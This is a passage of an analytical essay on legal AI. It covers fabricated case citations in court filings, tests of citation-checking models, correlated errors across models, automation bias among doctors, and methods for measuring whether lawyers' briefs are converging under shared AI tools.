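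Another California case shows how all four can fail. Torres was fighting a former partner for shared custody of a dog and visits with it. AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap*, a law firm's account, explains that neither side nor the court noticed that some of the cases cited in the dispute did not exist. Torres lost, and his own lawyer then drafted the court's written order, which relied on the same fabricated cases. The appeal court first dismissed his appeal because his lawyer had missed a deadline. Torres raised the fake cases only in his second attempt to revive it. Opposing counsel then told the court that one of them was real and that Torres's side had probably not searched the databases properly, according to an excerpt published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog.

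In March 2026, the appeal court agreed that the trial court had been wrong to rely on fictional cases, but let the order stand. According to ABA Journal's *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases*, it did so because Torres's side had submitted the order and had not objected until much later. Mixon (2026), an attorney at a Californian appeal court, argues in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* that the state's appeal courts should automatically reverse any decision that rests on fabricated authority, because nobody can review a decision based on cases that don't exist. Such a rule would help with fabricated cases, but it would be hard to extend to real cases that are overstated, because almost every losing side thinks the judge misread something.

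These cases involve invented authorities, which are the easiest mistakes to catch. A judge who uses AI is less likely to notice subtler mistakes, especially ones that support a decision already made. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite a study by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li of judges in Shenzhen, China, who decided the outcome first and then had a language model justify it. Liu and Li warn that the judges can easily overlook errors in reasoning that favours their own conclusion. A model told to justify a decision gives the judge only supporting arguments, without the reasons for doubt that an opponent's brief would provide.

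Judges can also mistake agreement between models for confirmation. Nielsen and colleagues describe how Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked several language models a question of statutory interpretation in *U.S. v. Deleon* (2024) and looked for a "common core" in their answers. This makes some sense for the ordinary meaning of a phrase, since the models learned from how people write. It would be much riskier for deciding what a case held, because rival models often share mistakes. Nielsen and colleagues hypothesize that judges will turn to AI mostly in hard cases, where it is more likely to fail.

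None of this applies to a case that neither side retrieved. The main protection there is the courts' own research. In federal appeals, about half of the cases that courts cited were in neither side's briefs, but that figure is from before lawyers and clerks used the same AI tools.

### Do the same fabrications recur?

If a model always invented the same case, the case could turn up in unrelated lawsuits and begin to look familiar. There is little evidence of this so far.

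The most famous fabricated case, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", could easily have spread. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers for citing it and other cases that ChatGPT had made up, and attached it to the ruling. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis at first loaded the full text of the fake case, with links to other fake cases that it cited. The companies removed the text within days. Three years later, other courts had cited the *Mata* ruling more than 260 times, but only one had cited "Varghese", as a warning. This is reassuring about courts, but it doesn't show how many lawyers have cited "Varghese" or another fabrication in a brief.

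Models can repeat a suspicious case name. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a reward that encouraged it to cite cases. A simple text search of 84 test answers then found 12 case names, five of which were "Boxx v. Long". The paper describes this repetition as a sign of a memorised pattern. However, the search shortened some names, and the paper warns that each one must be checked against a case database before it is called invented.

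Ordinary users ask different questions and get somewhat different answers each time, so recurrence is probably much rarer for them. Recurrence would be easy to measure because many of the decisions in Charlotin's database name the fake cases. Publishers could also list a fabrication that recurred, which would make it easier to stop. A recurring misdescription of a real case would be harder to stop because the citation is valid and the case may support some other point.

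### Can software do the checking?

Software could check for errors that human readers don't have time to look for. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues tested this by taking 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planting errors in half of them. They added 300 older AI-written descriptions of real cases. Models then searched the web and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, for up to 30 steps per excerpt. The table shows the share of each kind of error that four of the systems found.

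| Planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 94% | 100% | 84% |
| Name belongs to another case | 100% | 84% | 100% | 84% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% | 79% | 43% |
| Misdescribed holding | 83% | 66% | 60% | 51% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% | 19% | 26% |
| Share of all warnings that were correct | 41% | 76% | 17% | 21% |

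The systems were very good at finding non-existent cases but much less reliable at finding misdescriptions. GPT-5 did well on both, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. That proportion would probably be higher on ordinary briefs, which contain far fewer errors. The misdescriptions may also have been unusually easy to spot, because about six in ten of them came from obsolete models that got most of the holdings wrong.

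Some of the failures came from the free database, CourtListener. Liu and colleagues had kept in the test 132 correct citations that could not be found there. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Page numbers were hard to check because many are available only in Westlaw and Lexis. Checking tools that rely on the same free database could therefore raise the same false alarms even if their models were unrelated.

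Models do better when they are given the right decision. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of recent decisions by New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them. The models had to say whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it, or didn't address it. On average, they accepted as supported 4.3% of the contradicted claims and 15.4% of the unaddressed ones. One weak model, Llama 3.3, accepted 49% of the unaddressed claims, and without it that average falls to about 10%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted 3.7% of them, but it had helped build the test.

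This test also shows how often the models get the same claims wrong. At least three of the seven got 290 of the claims wrong. If their errors had been independent, their overall accuracy would imply about 50 such claims. All seven found unaddressed claims harder, and allowing for that raises the expected number to about 130. All seven models got eight claims wrong, when even the second calculation predicts far fewer than one. Most errors were specific to a few models, as Demir and Canbaz emphasise, so a second model would often help, but adding a second or third would help less than the models' separate accuracies suggest.

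Some of the shared errors are arguably harmless. In one example, the claim described a conviction for leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. The decision gave only the number of the traffic law, so the correct answer was that the decision didn't address the claim. Many models used their general knowledge of the law to accept the claim, as a lawyer might. But this would be dangerous if a model accepted a claim because it was good law in general when a lawyer needed to cite that particular court for it.

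Demir later tested a second model as a check, using the earlier questions in which the right holding was sometimes missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone picked a wrong holding in 18.4% of questions. The figure fell to 9.4% when Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider, a different kind of model, gave the same one. The check therefore caught about half of the wrong citations, and in the rest both models chose the same wrong holding. People also had more to review, because the share of questions sent to them even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

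In all these tests, the software checks citations that somebody has already made. None of them measures whether it would notice that a brief had left out an important case.

### Do people absorb a model's errors?

The court records show that lawyers file material that models made up, but not whether a whole profession's judgment has shifted towards a model's, because that requires knowing what people would have thought without the model. Spiro tried to measure this shift in forecasting, where both people's estimates and the outcomes are on record.

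The 568 events in Spiro's study came from yes-or-no questions that were resolved between 2019 and 2025 on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. The models might have seen some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

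These correlations are less alarming than they look, because every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose half of all events happen, and two people who know nothing about them make unrelated random forecasts that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors will still have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. The correlation alone is therefore weak evidence of a shared way of thinking. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

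To see whether such errors had passed to people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022 and compared each question's last community forecast before November with its first after the start of February 2023. The community had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But both the models and the community could have been moving towards the truth as news came in. Spiro therefore estimated how far each forecast moved towards the actual outcome, and how far it moved towards the models beyond that.

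Once Spiro controlled for the outcome, the models' effect on the community's forecast was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate was 0.023, so if the models' forecast was 50 points above the community's, the community's would rise by about one extra point, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 3.7. The forecasts also did not become less varied from question to question.

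This result can't rule out a modest influence. If the true effect was as large as the estimate, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it, and Spiro calculates that a proper test would need about 500 questions. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. Their community forecast had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the models, so they had good reason to ignore a chatbot. And because the community forecast is a median, it hardly moves if only a few people copy a model.

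The timing is a bigger problem, because by February 2023 ChatGPT had been available for only two months and the three models in the study did not exist yet. Spiro was in effect testing whether people had moved towards the views of later models. The result is very weak evidence about lawyers in 2026, who use these tools for much of their research.

In a third analysis, Spiro compared the topics on which people and models were most biased. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were similar, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. For example, both overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by 25 points. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. This change could easily be chance, since there were only five topics and 60 questions from the later period. Spiro suggests that the models had learned biases that people already held. If the same is true in law, a clerk who never uses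 AI could still overlook a model's mistake, because both had learned the same misunderstanding of a case.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical researchers have tested the influence of wrong advice more directly, by deliberately giving it to doctors. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans for *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

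These results compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without any. But they show how a shared bad suggestion can keep a second reader from catching the first reader's mistake. If two inexperienced radiologists each misread 80% of the scans that come with a bad suggestion, both will be wrong on about 64% of them, even if they work independently. Experience reduced these errors but fell far short of eliminating them.

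In a larger experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points, and adding images that explained the model's reasoning did not significantly reduce the harm. Legal tools usually support their answers with citations, which are easier to check than a highlighted patch on an X-ray, but lawyers have to open them to benefit from this.

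Zöller and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They combined doctors' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models. Mixed groups of doctors and models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. But the doctors had made their diagnoses without seeing the models' answers. The mammography experiment suggests that if they had read those answers first, many would have made the models' mistakes too, and the mixed groups would have lost much of their advantage.

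## How could a profession detect that its work is converging?

A brief that relies on the same four decisions as a hundred others looks normal when read alone. To detect convergence, someone has to compare many briefs on the same question and measure how similar they are. Work can converge in its sources, arguments, wording or mistakes, and no single measure covers all of these.

### Counting shared sources

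The simplest measure is the overlap between two briefs' lists of authorities:

overlap = cases that both briefs cite / all the different cases that either brief cites

It runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical lists). The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market, covers a whole group of briefs at once. Each case has a share, s, of all the group's citations, and the index is the sum of the squared shares:

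Herfindahl index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Suppose four briefs on the pass-through defence cite five cases each, for 20 citations in total. All four cite the same leading case, and each also cites four cases that no other brief does. Any two briefs then share one case out of nine, an overlap of 0.11. The leading case accounts for 0.2 of the citations and the other 16 cases for 0.05 each, so the index is 0.2² + 16 × 0.05², or 0.08. Now suppose all four briefs cite the same four cases and each adds one of its own. Any two briefs then share four cases out of six, an overlap of 0.67, and the index is 4 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.05², or 0.17.

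| | One case in common | Four cases in common |
|---|---|---|
| Different cases across the four briefs | 17 | 8 |
| Overlap between any two briefs | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Courts learn of fewer than half as many cases from the second set of briefs as from the first, even if every citation in both sets is accurate and no single brief is wrong.

The Herfindahl index depends on how many briefs are in the group. If 100 briefs follow the first pattern, the index falls to 0.04, although any two of them still overlap by 0.11. An analyst comparing 2019 with 2026 should therefore draw the same number of briefs from each year.

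Like citation stickiness, overlap rises by chance when briefs cite more cases. If lawyers choose at random among 40 suitable decisions, two briefs that cite ten each will overlap by about 0.14, and two that cite 20 each by about 0.33. Newer models put more citations in each document, so overlap could rise even if lawyers' preferences stayed the same. Overlap can also be low because one brief cites many more cases than the other. If one cites five cases and another cites the same five plus 45 more, they overlap by only 0.1.

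A profession can correct for chance by simulating briefs of the same length that choose their citations at random, then reporting how far the measured concentration exceeds the simulated one. Alemohammad and colleagues did this in their experiment with scientific papers. An even spread of citations over the 120 papers would give a Herfindahl index of 0.0083, random choice gave 0.0091, and the eleven models scored between 0.0120 and 0.0157. Their results also show why one measure of concentration isn't enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a larger share of its citations to the twelve papers it cited most than any other model did, but four models had a higher Herfindahl index.

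Simulating random choice is harder in law, because nobody has a list of all the decisions that would support a given point. An analyst could pool every case that any brief or judgment has cited for that point. But if lawyers have already converged, the pool will be small, and their agreement will look like chance. The pool should therefore come mainly from filings that predate the tools.

A third measure is the share of citations that go to rarely cited cases, which might be defined as those that courts had cited fewer than ten times by the end of 2022. The date has to be fixed because a case that AI tools recommend to everyone soon stops being rare. Decisions issued after that date need a separate count. The share can also rise while lawyers cite a narrower range of cases. If a hundred lawyers all cite the same four obscure cases, all their citations go to rare cases and the overlap between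 their briefs is 1. Liu and colleagues found a fall in how famous ChatGPT's chosen cases are, which would count as more variety on this measure.

### Comparing wording and arguments

Two briefs can cite the same cases for different purposes, so an analyst also has to compare the text. Word-sequence methods break each document into short runs of words and count the runs in common. A common version, TF-IDF, gives each run a weight:

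weight = times it appears in the document × log(number of documents / number of documents containing it)

A stock phrase such as "motion to dismiss" then counts for little and an unusual phrase for a lot. If a and b are the two documents' weights for each run, their similarity is:

similarity = sum of (a × b) / (√(sum of a²) × √(sum of b²))

It is 0 if the documents have no runs in common and 1 if they use the same runs in the same proportions. Three sentences from the landlord's dispute show what this measure misses:

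- A: The tenant received reasonable notice before entry.
- B: The tenant received no reasonable notice before entry.
- C: The landlord warned the renter in good time.

With two-word runs and equal weights, A and B have a similarity of 0.77, although they contradict each other. A and C mean nearly the same thing but score 0.

Meaning-based methods use a model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The same formula then compares the lists. This should rate A and C as similar, but it may also rate A and B as similar, because both are about a tenant and notice. An analyst therefore has to test the method before relying on it.

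Burtch tested whether the similarity measures could distinguish approach from wording, using artificial programs that combined five modelling approaches with five ways of naming variables. The meaning-based measure placed programs closer together when they took the same approach, and the word-sequence measure did so when they used the same names. Without this check, the finding that programmers had converged in wording but not clearly in approach would mean little. To test a measure for legal briefs, lawyers could write five arguments in five styles each, on both sides of a dispute. If the measure grouped the briefs by style or topic, it couldn't show whether arguments had converged.

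Average similarity can be misleading in an adversarial system. Suppose 50 claimants' briefs all make one argument and 50 defendants' briefs all make another. About half of all pairs will be far apart, so the briefs will look reasonably varied on average even though they contain only two arguments. Comparing briefs on the same side works better. Lawyers could also list the arguments in each brief and apply the overlap and Herfindahl formulas to arguments instead of cases. A model could list them more cheaply, but lawyers would need to check a sample because the model might classify an unusual argument as a familiar one.

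### Measuring whether tools fail together

To find out whether the shared material is wrong, someone has to know the right answers. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure for this. They wanted to know how often the same person gets a bad result from every algorithm, and their formula also works for legal questions:

joint-failure ratio = share of questions that every tool gets wrong / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

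f₁ to fₖ are the error rates of the k tools. A ratio of 1 means the tools all fail together as often as independent tools would, and 0 means they never all fail on the same question.

Suppose three research tools each misstate 10% of legal rules. If their errors were independent, all three would misstate the same 0.1% of rules. If testers find that all three misstate the same 4% of rules, the shared error rate is 40 times what independent errors would produce.

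The ratio can rise even when joint failures become less common. Three tools that shared one answer on about 39% of rules and worked independently on the rest would produce that 4% joint failure rate. If each tool's error rate then fell from 10% to 5% and the tools still shared answers on the same proportion of rules, all three would fail together on only 2% of rules. The rate expected under independence would fall to 0.0125%, so the ratio would rise from 40 to about 158. Testers should therefore publish the joint failure rate alongside the ratio.

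Real systems show the same effect. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined three commercial AI systems on each of 11 datasets. Its results form a grid with a row for each item and a column for each system, so a row of failures is an item that every system got wrong. The table shows four of the datasets, with ratios calculated from the published error rates.

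| Task | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of film reviews | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| Recognising spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Judging the tone of takeaway reviews | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| Recognising spoken commands | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 |

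The systems failed together more often on all 11 datasets than they would have if their failures were independent. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures was highest on one of the tasks where joint failure was rarest, so a high ratio alone doesn't identify the most dangerous situation.

Toups and colleagues also followed the systems from 2020 to 2022. When one improved, both its rivals had misjudged only about 10% of the items it newly got right, compared with 27% of the items it could have fixed. Amazon's system for takeaway reviews corrected 78 reviews that both rivals had misjudged, but began to misjudge 78 others that both rivals also got wrong. A legal publisher could therefore truthfully announce that its tool had become more accurate even though it shared as many mistakes with its rivals as before.

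Shared difficulty could explain some of these results. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone would be enough if about a quarter of the items were roughly 3.5 times as likely as average to cause an error. They call this extreme, but it might be ordinary in law, where some points are settled and others have hardly come up. They keep independence as their baseline because which items are hard depends on who is answering.

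In a comparison of two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, the dermatologists' failures coincided even more than the models' did. On images that both dermatologists got right, the models failed together about as often as they would if their errors were independent. A test for convergence in legal work should therefore put the same questions to lawyers working without AI.

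A profession needs to test its products for shared failures, because knowing which ones share a supplier isn't enough. Bommasani and colleagues found that training models on the same data generally made their failures coincide more, but sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. On a task with photographs of faces, models built on a shared foundation model failed together less than models trained from scratch. When developers kept the foundation model unchanged and trained only a final layer, the resulting models failed together more than when developers retrained all of it.

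To run the test in law, researchers would put several hundred questions with settled answers to CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, repeat each question, and have lawyers mark the results. They should record each wrong answer, because three different misstatements of a rule count as a joint failure, but anyone who compared them would notice the disagreement. If all three tools failed on 12 of 300 questions, the ratio of 40 between observed joint failures and those expected under independence would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23 to 69, treating the individual error rates as known. This sample would be large enough to reject independence but too small to detect small changes from year to year. The test would also miss mistakes on unsettled points, because lawyers would have no agreed answer to mark against.

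### Finding out who used AI

Tests of tools can't show what lawyers file. To link convergence in filings to AI, researchers need to know who used it.

Asking lawyers to declare their AI use has worked badly. Canada's Federal Court has required a declaration since late 2023 when a submission contains AI-generated content, but only "three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 had one, according to CBA National's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*. The court's chief justice, Paul Crampton, says that more than half the people in conference audiences raise their hands when asked who uses AI (Law360 Canada's *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*). Some of them may use it only for tasks that need no declaration, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found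 that authors in Britain and Sweden also consistently failed to disclose AI use, despite strong recommendations to do so.

The alternative is to look for signs of AI in the text. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) does this for people who sue without a lawyer in US federal courts. Across about 2.8 million civil filings from 2008 to 2025, the share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards. The text analysis covers only 12,842 complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit), from two broad categories that include civil rights cases.

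Cohen-Sasson ranked each complaint on three features associated with AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. A complaint was flagged if its average rank was above the 75th percentile. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT, so the relevant figure is the increase over the earlier rate. That increase was 13.9% of complaints that people drafted freely and 4.3% of those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI-written prose. With other cut-offs, the 13.9% figure ranged from 10.3% to 15.4%.

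The best evidence that the flag detects something real is that the three features increasingly appear together. Before ChatGPT, 2.1% of complaints ranked high on all three, which was 1.33 times the rate expected if the features were unrelated. Afterwards the share was 8.3%, or 2.60 times the expected rate. Cohen-Sasson also reports a correlation of 0.94 between the quarterly rate of flagged complaints and ChatGPT's weekly users. This is much weaker evidence, because almost anything that rose steadily over those eleven quarters would show a similar correlation.

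The 13.9% could be too high or too low. If the increase on court forms came from a general change in how people write, the same change might account for 4.3 points of the 13.9, leaving 9.6. But people can also use AI to fill in forms, so some of that increase may reflect AI use. The flag misses people who used AI for research, translation or light editing, as Cohen-Sasson points out. This is a serious gap for studying correlated errors, because research is the use most likely to give different people the same sources and mistakes.

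The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in other recent complaints that people drafted freely. Among the cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. Cohen-Sasson did not measure whether the flagged complaints cited the same cases. A test for convergence should compare their citations rather than their wording, because the flag selects complaints with even sentences and AI-favoured words. Flagged complaints will therefore sound alike whether or not AI has made people's writing converge.

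In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran 200 federal complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026, including complaints by lawyers, through a commercial detector called Pangram.

| Year of complaint | Share flagged as containing AI text |
|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 0.1% (1 of 800) |
| 2023 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | 18.0% |

The sample has only 200 complaints a year, so the last figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 24%. It also combines complaints by lawyers with those by people representing themselves, so it can't show how much AI text lawyers file.

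Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram did not use legal text, and that AI detectors often flag people writing in a second language. The single false alarm in 800 older complaints addresses the first objection well but the second less well, because the sample has disproportionately few self-represented people. The response also cites a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut a detector's success rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. Lawyers routinely rewrite drafts, so a detector probably misses more of their AI use than of other people's.

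Researchers can also estimate how much of a collection is AI-written without judging any single document. Suppose a word appears in 1% of sentences that lawyers wrote before ChatGPT and in 5% of AI-written sentences. If it appears in 2% of a firm's recent sentences, about a quarter of them are AI-written, because 2% is a quarter of the way from 1% to 5%. In practice, the method combines many words. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes one such estimate, which found that AI had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release. This approach could rank law firms by their use of AI without accusing any particular lawyer. It would need samples of text from legal AI products, and it would overestimate use if lawyers had picked up the vocabulary from reading AI text.

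Firms and vendors already hold better evidence privately. Firms know when each office received a tool, and vendors know how often people use it. A firm could share access dates and monthly usage totals without revealing anything about a client. These records would also cover lawyers who use AI for research but write every word themselves.

### A study of real filings

Shah and Levy leave for future work the question of whether cases are becoming more alike under shared tools. A study could answer it by comparing pairs of briefs that argue the same side of the same issue, in the same court and year, but come from different lawsuits and firms. For example, one set might contain defendants' briefs opposing class actions in Northern California on the ground that the shops passed on different shares of the price increase.

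Researchers would sort firms into heavy and light users from their access records, then measure overlap within each group before and after the heavy users adopted the tool. The estimated effect is:

effect = (heavy users after − heavy users before) − (light users after − light users before)

These invented figures show how it works.

| Average overlap between paired briefs | Before | After | Change |
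|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 0.10 | 0.16 | +0.06 |
| Light users | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.02 |

The effect is 0.04. This calculation uses the light users' increase to estimate what would have changed without the tool, so the two groups must have followed similar trends beforehand. Researchers could check this by repeating the calculation as if the heavy users had adopted the tool in 2019. If they still found an effect, something else must be making those firms' briefs more alike.

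New precedents are the most obvious alternative explanation for increased overlap in citations. Matching the groups by issue and court helps, because both groups can then cite a new decision. It is safer to also recalculate the overlap using only optional citations to decisions that were available throughout the study.

Templates can also make briefs look alike. Lawyers have long reused passages on routine matters, such as the standard for dismissing a case, and a firm may introduce new templates at the same time as AI. Excluding pairs of briefs from the same firm removes much of this similarity. Researchers should also delete passages that already appeared in many briefs before AI tools arrived.

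Changes in who files could make complaints more alike even if nobody changed how they work. In Cohen-Sasson's data, filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while filings by represented plaintiffs fell from 31,654 to 30,637. Georgetown Law argues in its response that household debt and weaker federal enforcement may explain much of the growth in self-representation. Whatever the cause, averages over all complaints before and after adoption would cover different mixes of filers. The study should follow lawyers who filed both before and after adoption, and analyse self-represented people separately.

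The light users are an imperfect comparison group, because almost everyone had access to ChatGPT from the day of its release. Some will use AI without their firm's knowledge, and others will copy citations from heavy users' briefs. Both would make the estimated effect too small. But firms bought legal AI products at different times, so researchers can check whether overlap rises soon after each firm started using one.

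The same data could help separate the effects of a shared product from those of a shared model. If pairs that both used CoCounsel became more alike, but pairs in which one used CoCounsel and the other used Harvey did not, the cause would probably be CoCounsel's search or instructions. If both kinds of pair converged equally, the models, or what they have in common, would be a more likely cause.

A hundred briefs make 4,950 pairs, but each brief appears in 99 of them, so treating the pairs as independent would overstate the evidence. To account for this, researchers can shuffle the adoption dates among the firms thousands of times and see how often chance alone produces an effect as large as the observed one.

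This design would measure agreement but not mistakes. To find mistakes, experienced lawyers could research a sample of the cases without AI and read every decision the briefs relied on. They could then count how often both sides misstated the same decision or missed the same important one. This review would be expensive, but it is the only part of the study that could reveal omissions.

### Which records are open

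The United States has the best public records for such a study. Federal courts put most filings on PACER, a paid online system, and CourtListener offers many of them free. Liu and colleagues used it to collect 245 briefs that lawyers filed in 13 federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, which provide a baseline from before ChatGPT. The Supreme Court publishes briefs on its website, and *BriefMe* (2025) used them to build a test of how well AI can help write briefs. But specialists write many Supreme Court briefs, so they are a poor guide to everyday practice.

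CourtListener's collection is not a random sample. Users of a browser extension uploaded much of it, and Shah and Levy note that these users are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers. Only 54 of the 94 federal trial courts provide a full feed of new entries in their case files, and the feeds list the documents but don't include their text. Studying state and local courts, which handle more than 90% of American civil litigation, would require separate data of varying quality.

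In January 2026, England began a two-year pilot that gives the public online access to some documents from trials and hearings, including skeleton arguments, the written outlines that English lawyers give the judge (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *New pilot to provide greater access to Commercial Court case documents*). *Access granted*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, explains that the pilot covers only certain commercial and financial courts and excludes private hearings and people without lawyers. Because it applies to documents filed for or used in hearings during the pilot, it includes almost nothing from before lawyers had AI. Researchers could compare lawyers who use AI heavily with those who use it lightly, but they couldn't tell whether the two groups differed before they had AI.

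Court records don't show the advice lawyers give in private, the contracts they draft, or the claims they tell clients to drop. A bar association could study advice by sending the same invented problem to a few hundred consenting lawyers and comparing their answers. It would need to run the study more than once, starting before the remaining light users of AI adopt the same tools as other lawyers.

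## When is uniformity worth having, and what keeps mistakes independent?

Two people who commit the same offence in the same circumstances should get similar sentences, but courts without AI often fall short of this. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. This variation doesn't test legal arguments or catch mistakes, so a shared tool that removed it would make the law fairer.

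### The case for a shared tool

Coan and Surden (2025) trace the hope for clear, predictable law that leaves less room for a judge's own views back at least to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Posner and Saran (2025) provide some of the best evidence that language models could deliver such law in *Judge AI*. They gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern.

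Posner described another experiment in an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

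Neither Posner nor Saran concludes that models should replace judges. Law students had responded to the war crimes case much as GPT-4o did, and Posner asked the lecture audience whether they would want law students as judges. Claude drafted a summary of the paper, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which suggests that AI could be valuable where rules should apply strictly and emotion might cloud judgment. Posner and Saran added a note that they doubt there are many such cases.

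Katz and Zamir (2026) are more favourable to uniformity. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, they compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals across about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions varied far less than the people's, and Katz and Zamir consider consistency generally a virtue, though one with shortcomings. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) go much further in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*. They sell an automated arbitrator, which they promote as predictable and cheap, at a flat $10,000 per dispute instead of $100,000.

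A shared tool can also improve the weakest work. University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a Stanford study in which 16 law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' without knowing who had written each one. The answers were short explanations for contract law students, which is quite different from advising a client. But if a tool can outdo law professors at this, it can probably help an overworked lawyer in an unfamiliar field, and that lawyer's client may care very little that other clients get the same advice.

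Uniformity is useful in standard documents. If a thousand companies use the same confidentiality clause, a single ruling on its meaning clarifies it for all of them, and a lawyer who receives the usual form needs to read only the changes. Even Everhard and Nuara, who warn of a monoculture trap, accept convergence in confidentiality agreements and routine software contracts. But a flaw in a shared clause would affect every company that uses it.

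Equal treatment requires judges to use the same model, and using AI doesn't guarantee that. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, found that a model agreed with itself 86% of the time when it repeated a task, while different models agreed with each other 76% of the time. People agreed 81% of the time in one earlier study and 66% in another. The tasks didn't involve law, but if models behave similarly in court, judges using different models could treat like cases differently. Equal treatment would improve most if every judge used the same model, but their mistakes would also coincide most.

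### Settled law and open questions

Consistency can reduce the average error while making the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose the right sentence for an offence is 24 months. Judges working alone average 24 months, with a standard deviation of 6, and a model recommends 28 every time. The judges' average squared error is 36 and the model's is 16. If the judges' sentences follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of defendants would get a longer sentence from a judge than from the model.

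However, the judges' errors roughly cancel out over a thousand defendants, whereas the model adds 4,000 months of prison. An appeal court could also see that the judges disagreed and ask which of them was right, but it would find no such disagreement in the model's sentences. This matters because real models may be biased in one direction. Patel and colleagues found that models accepted longer detention than people did.

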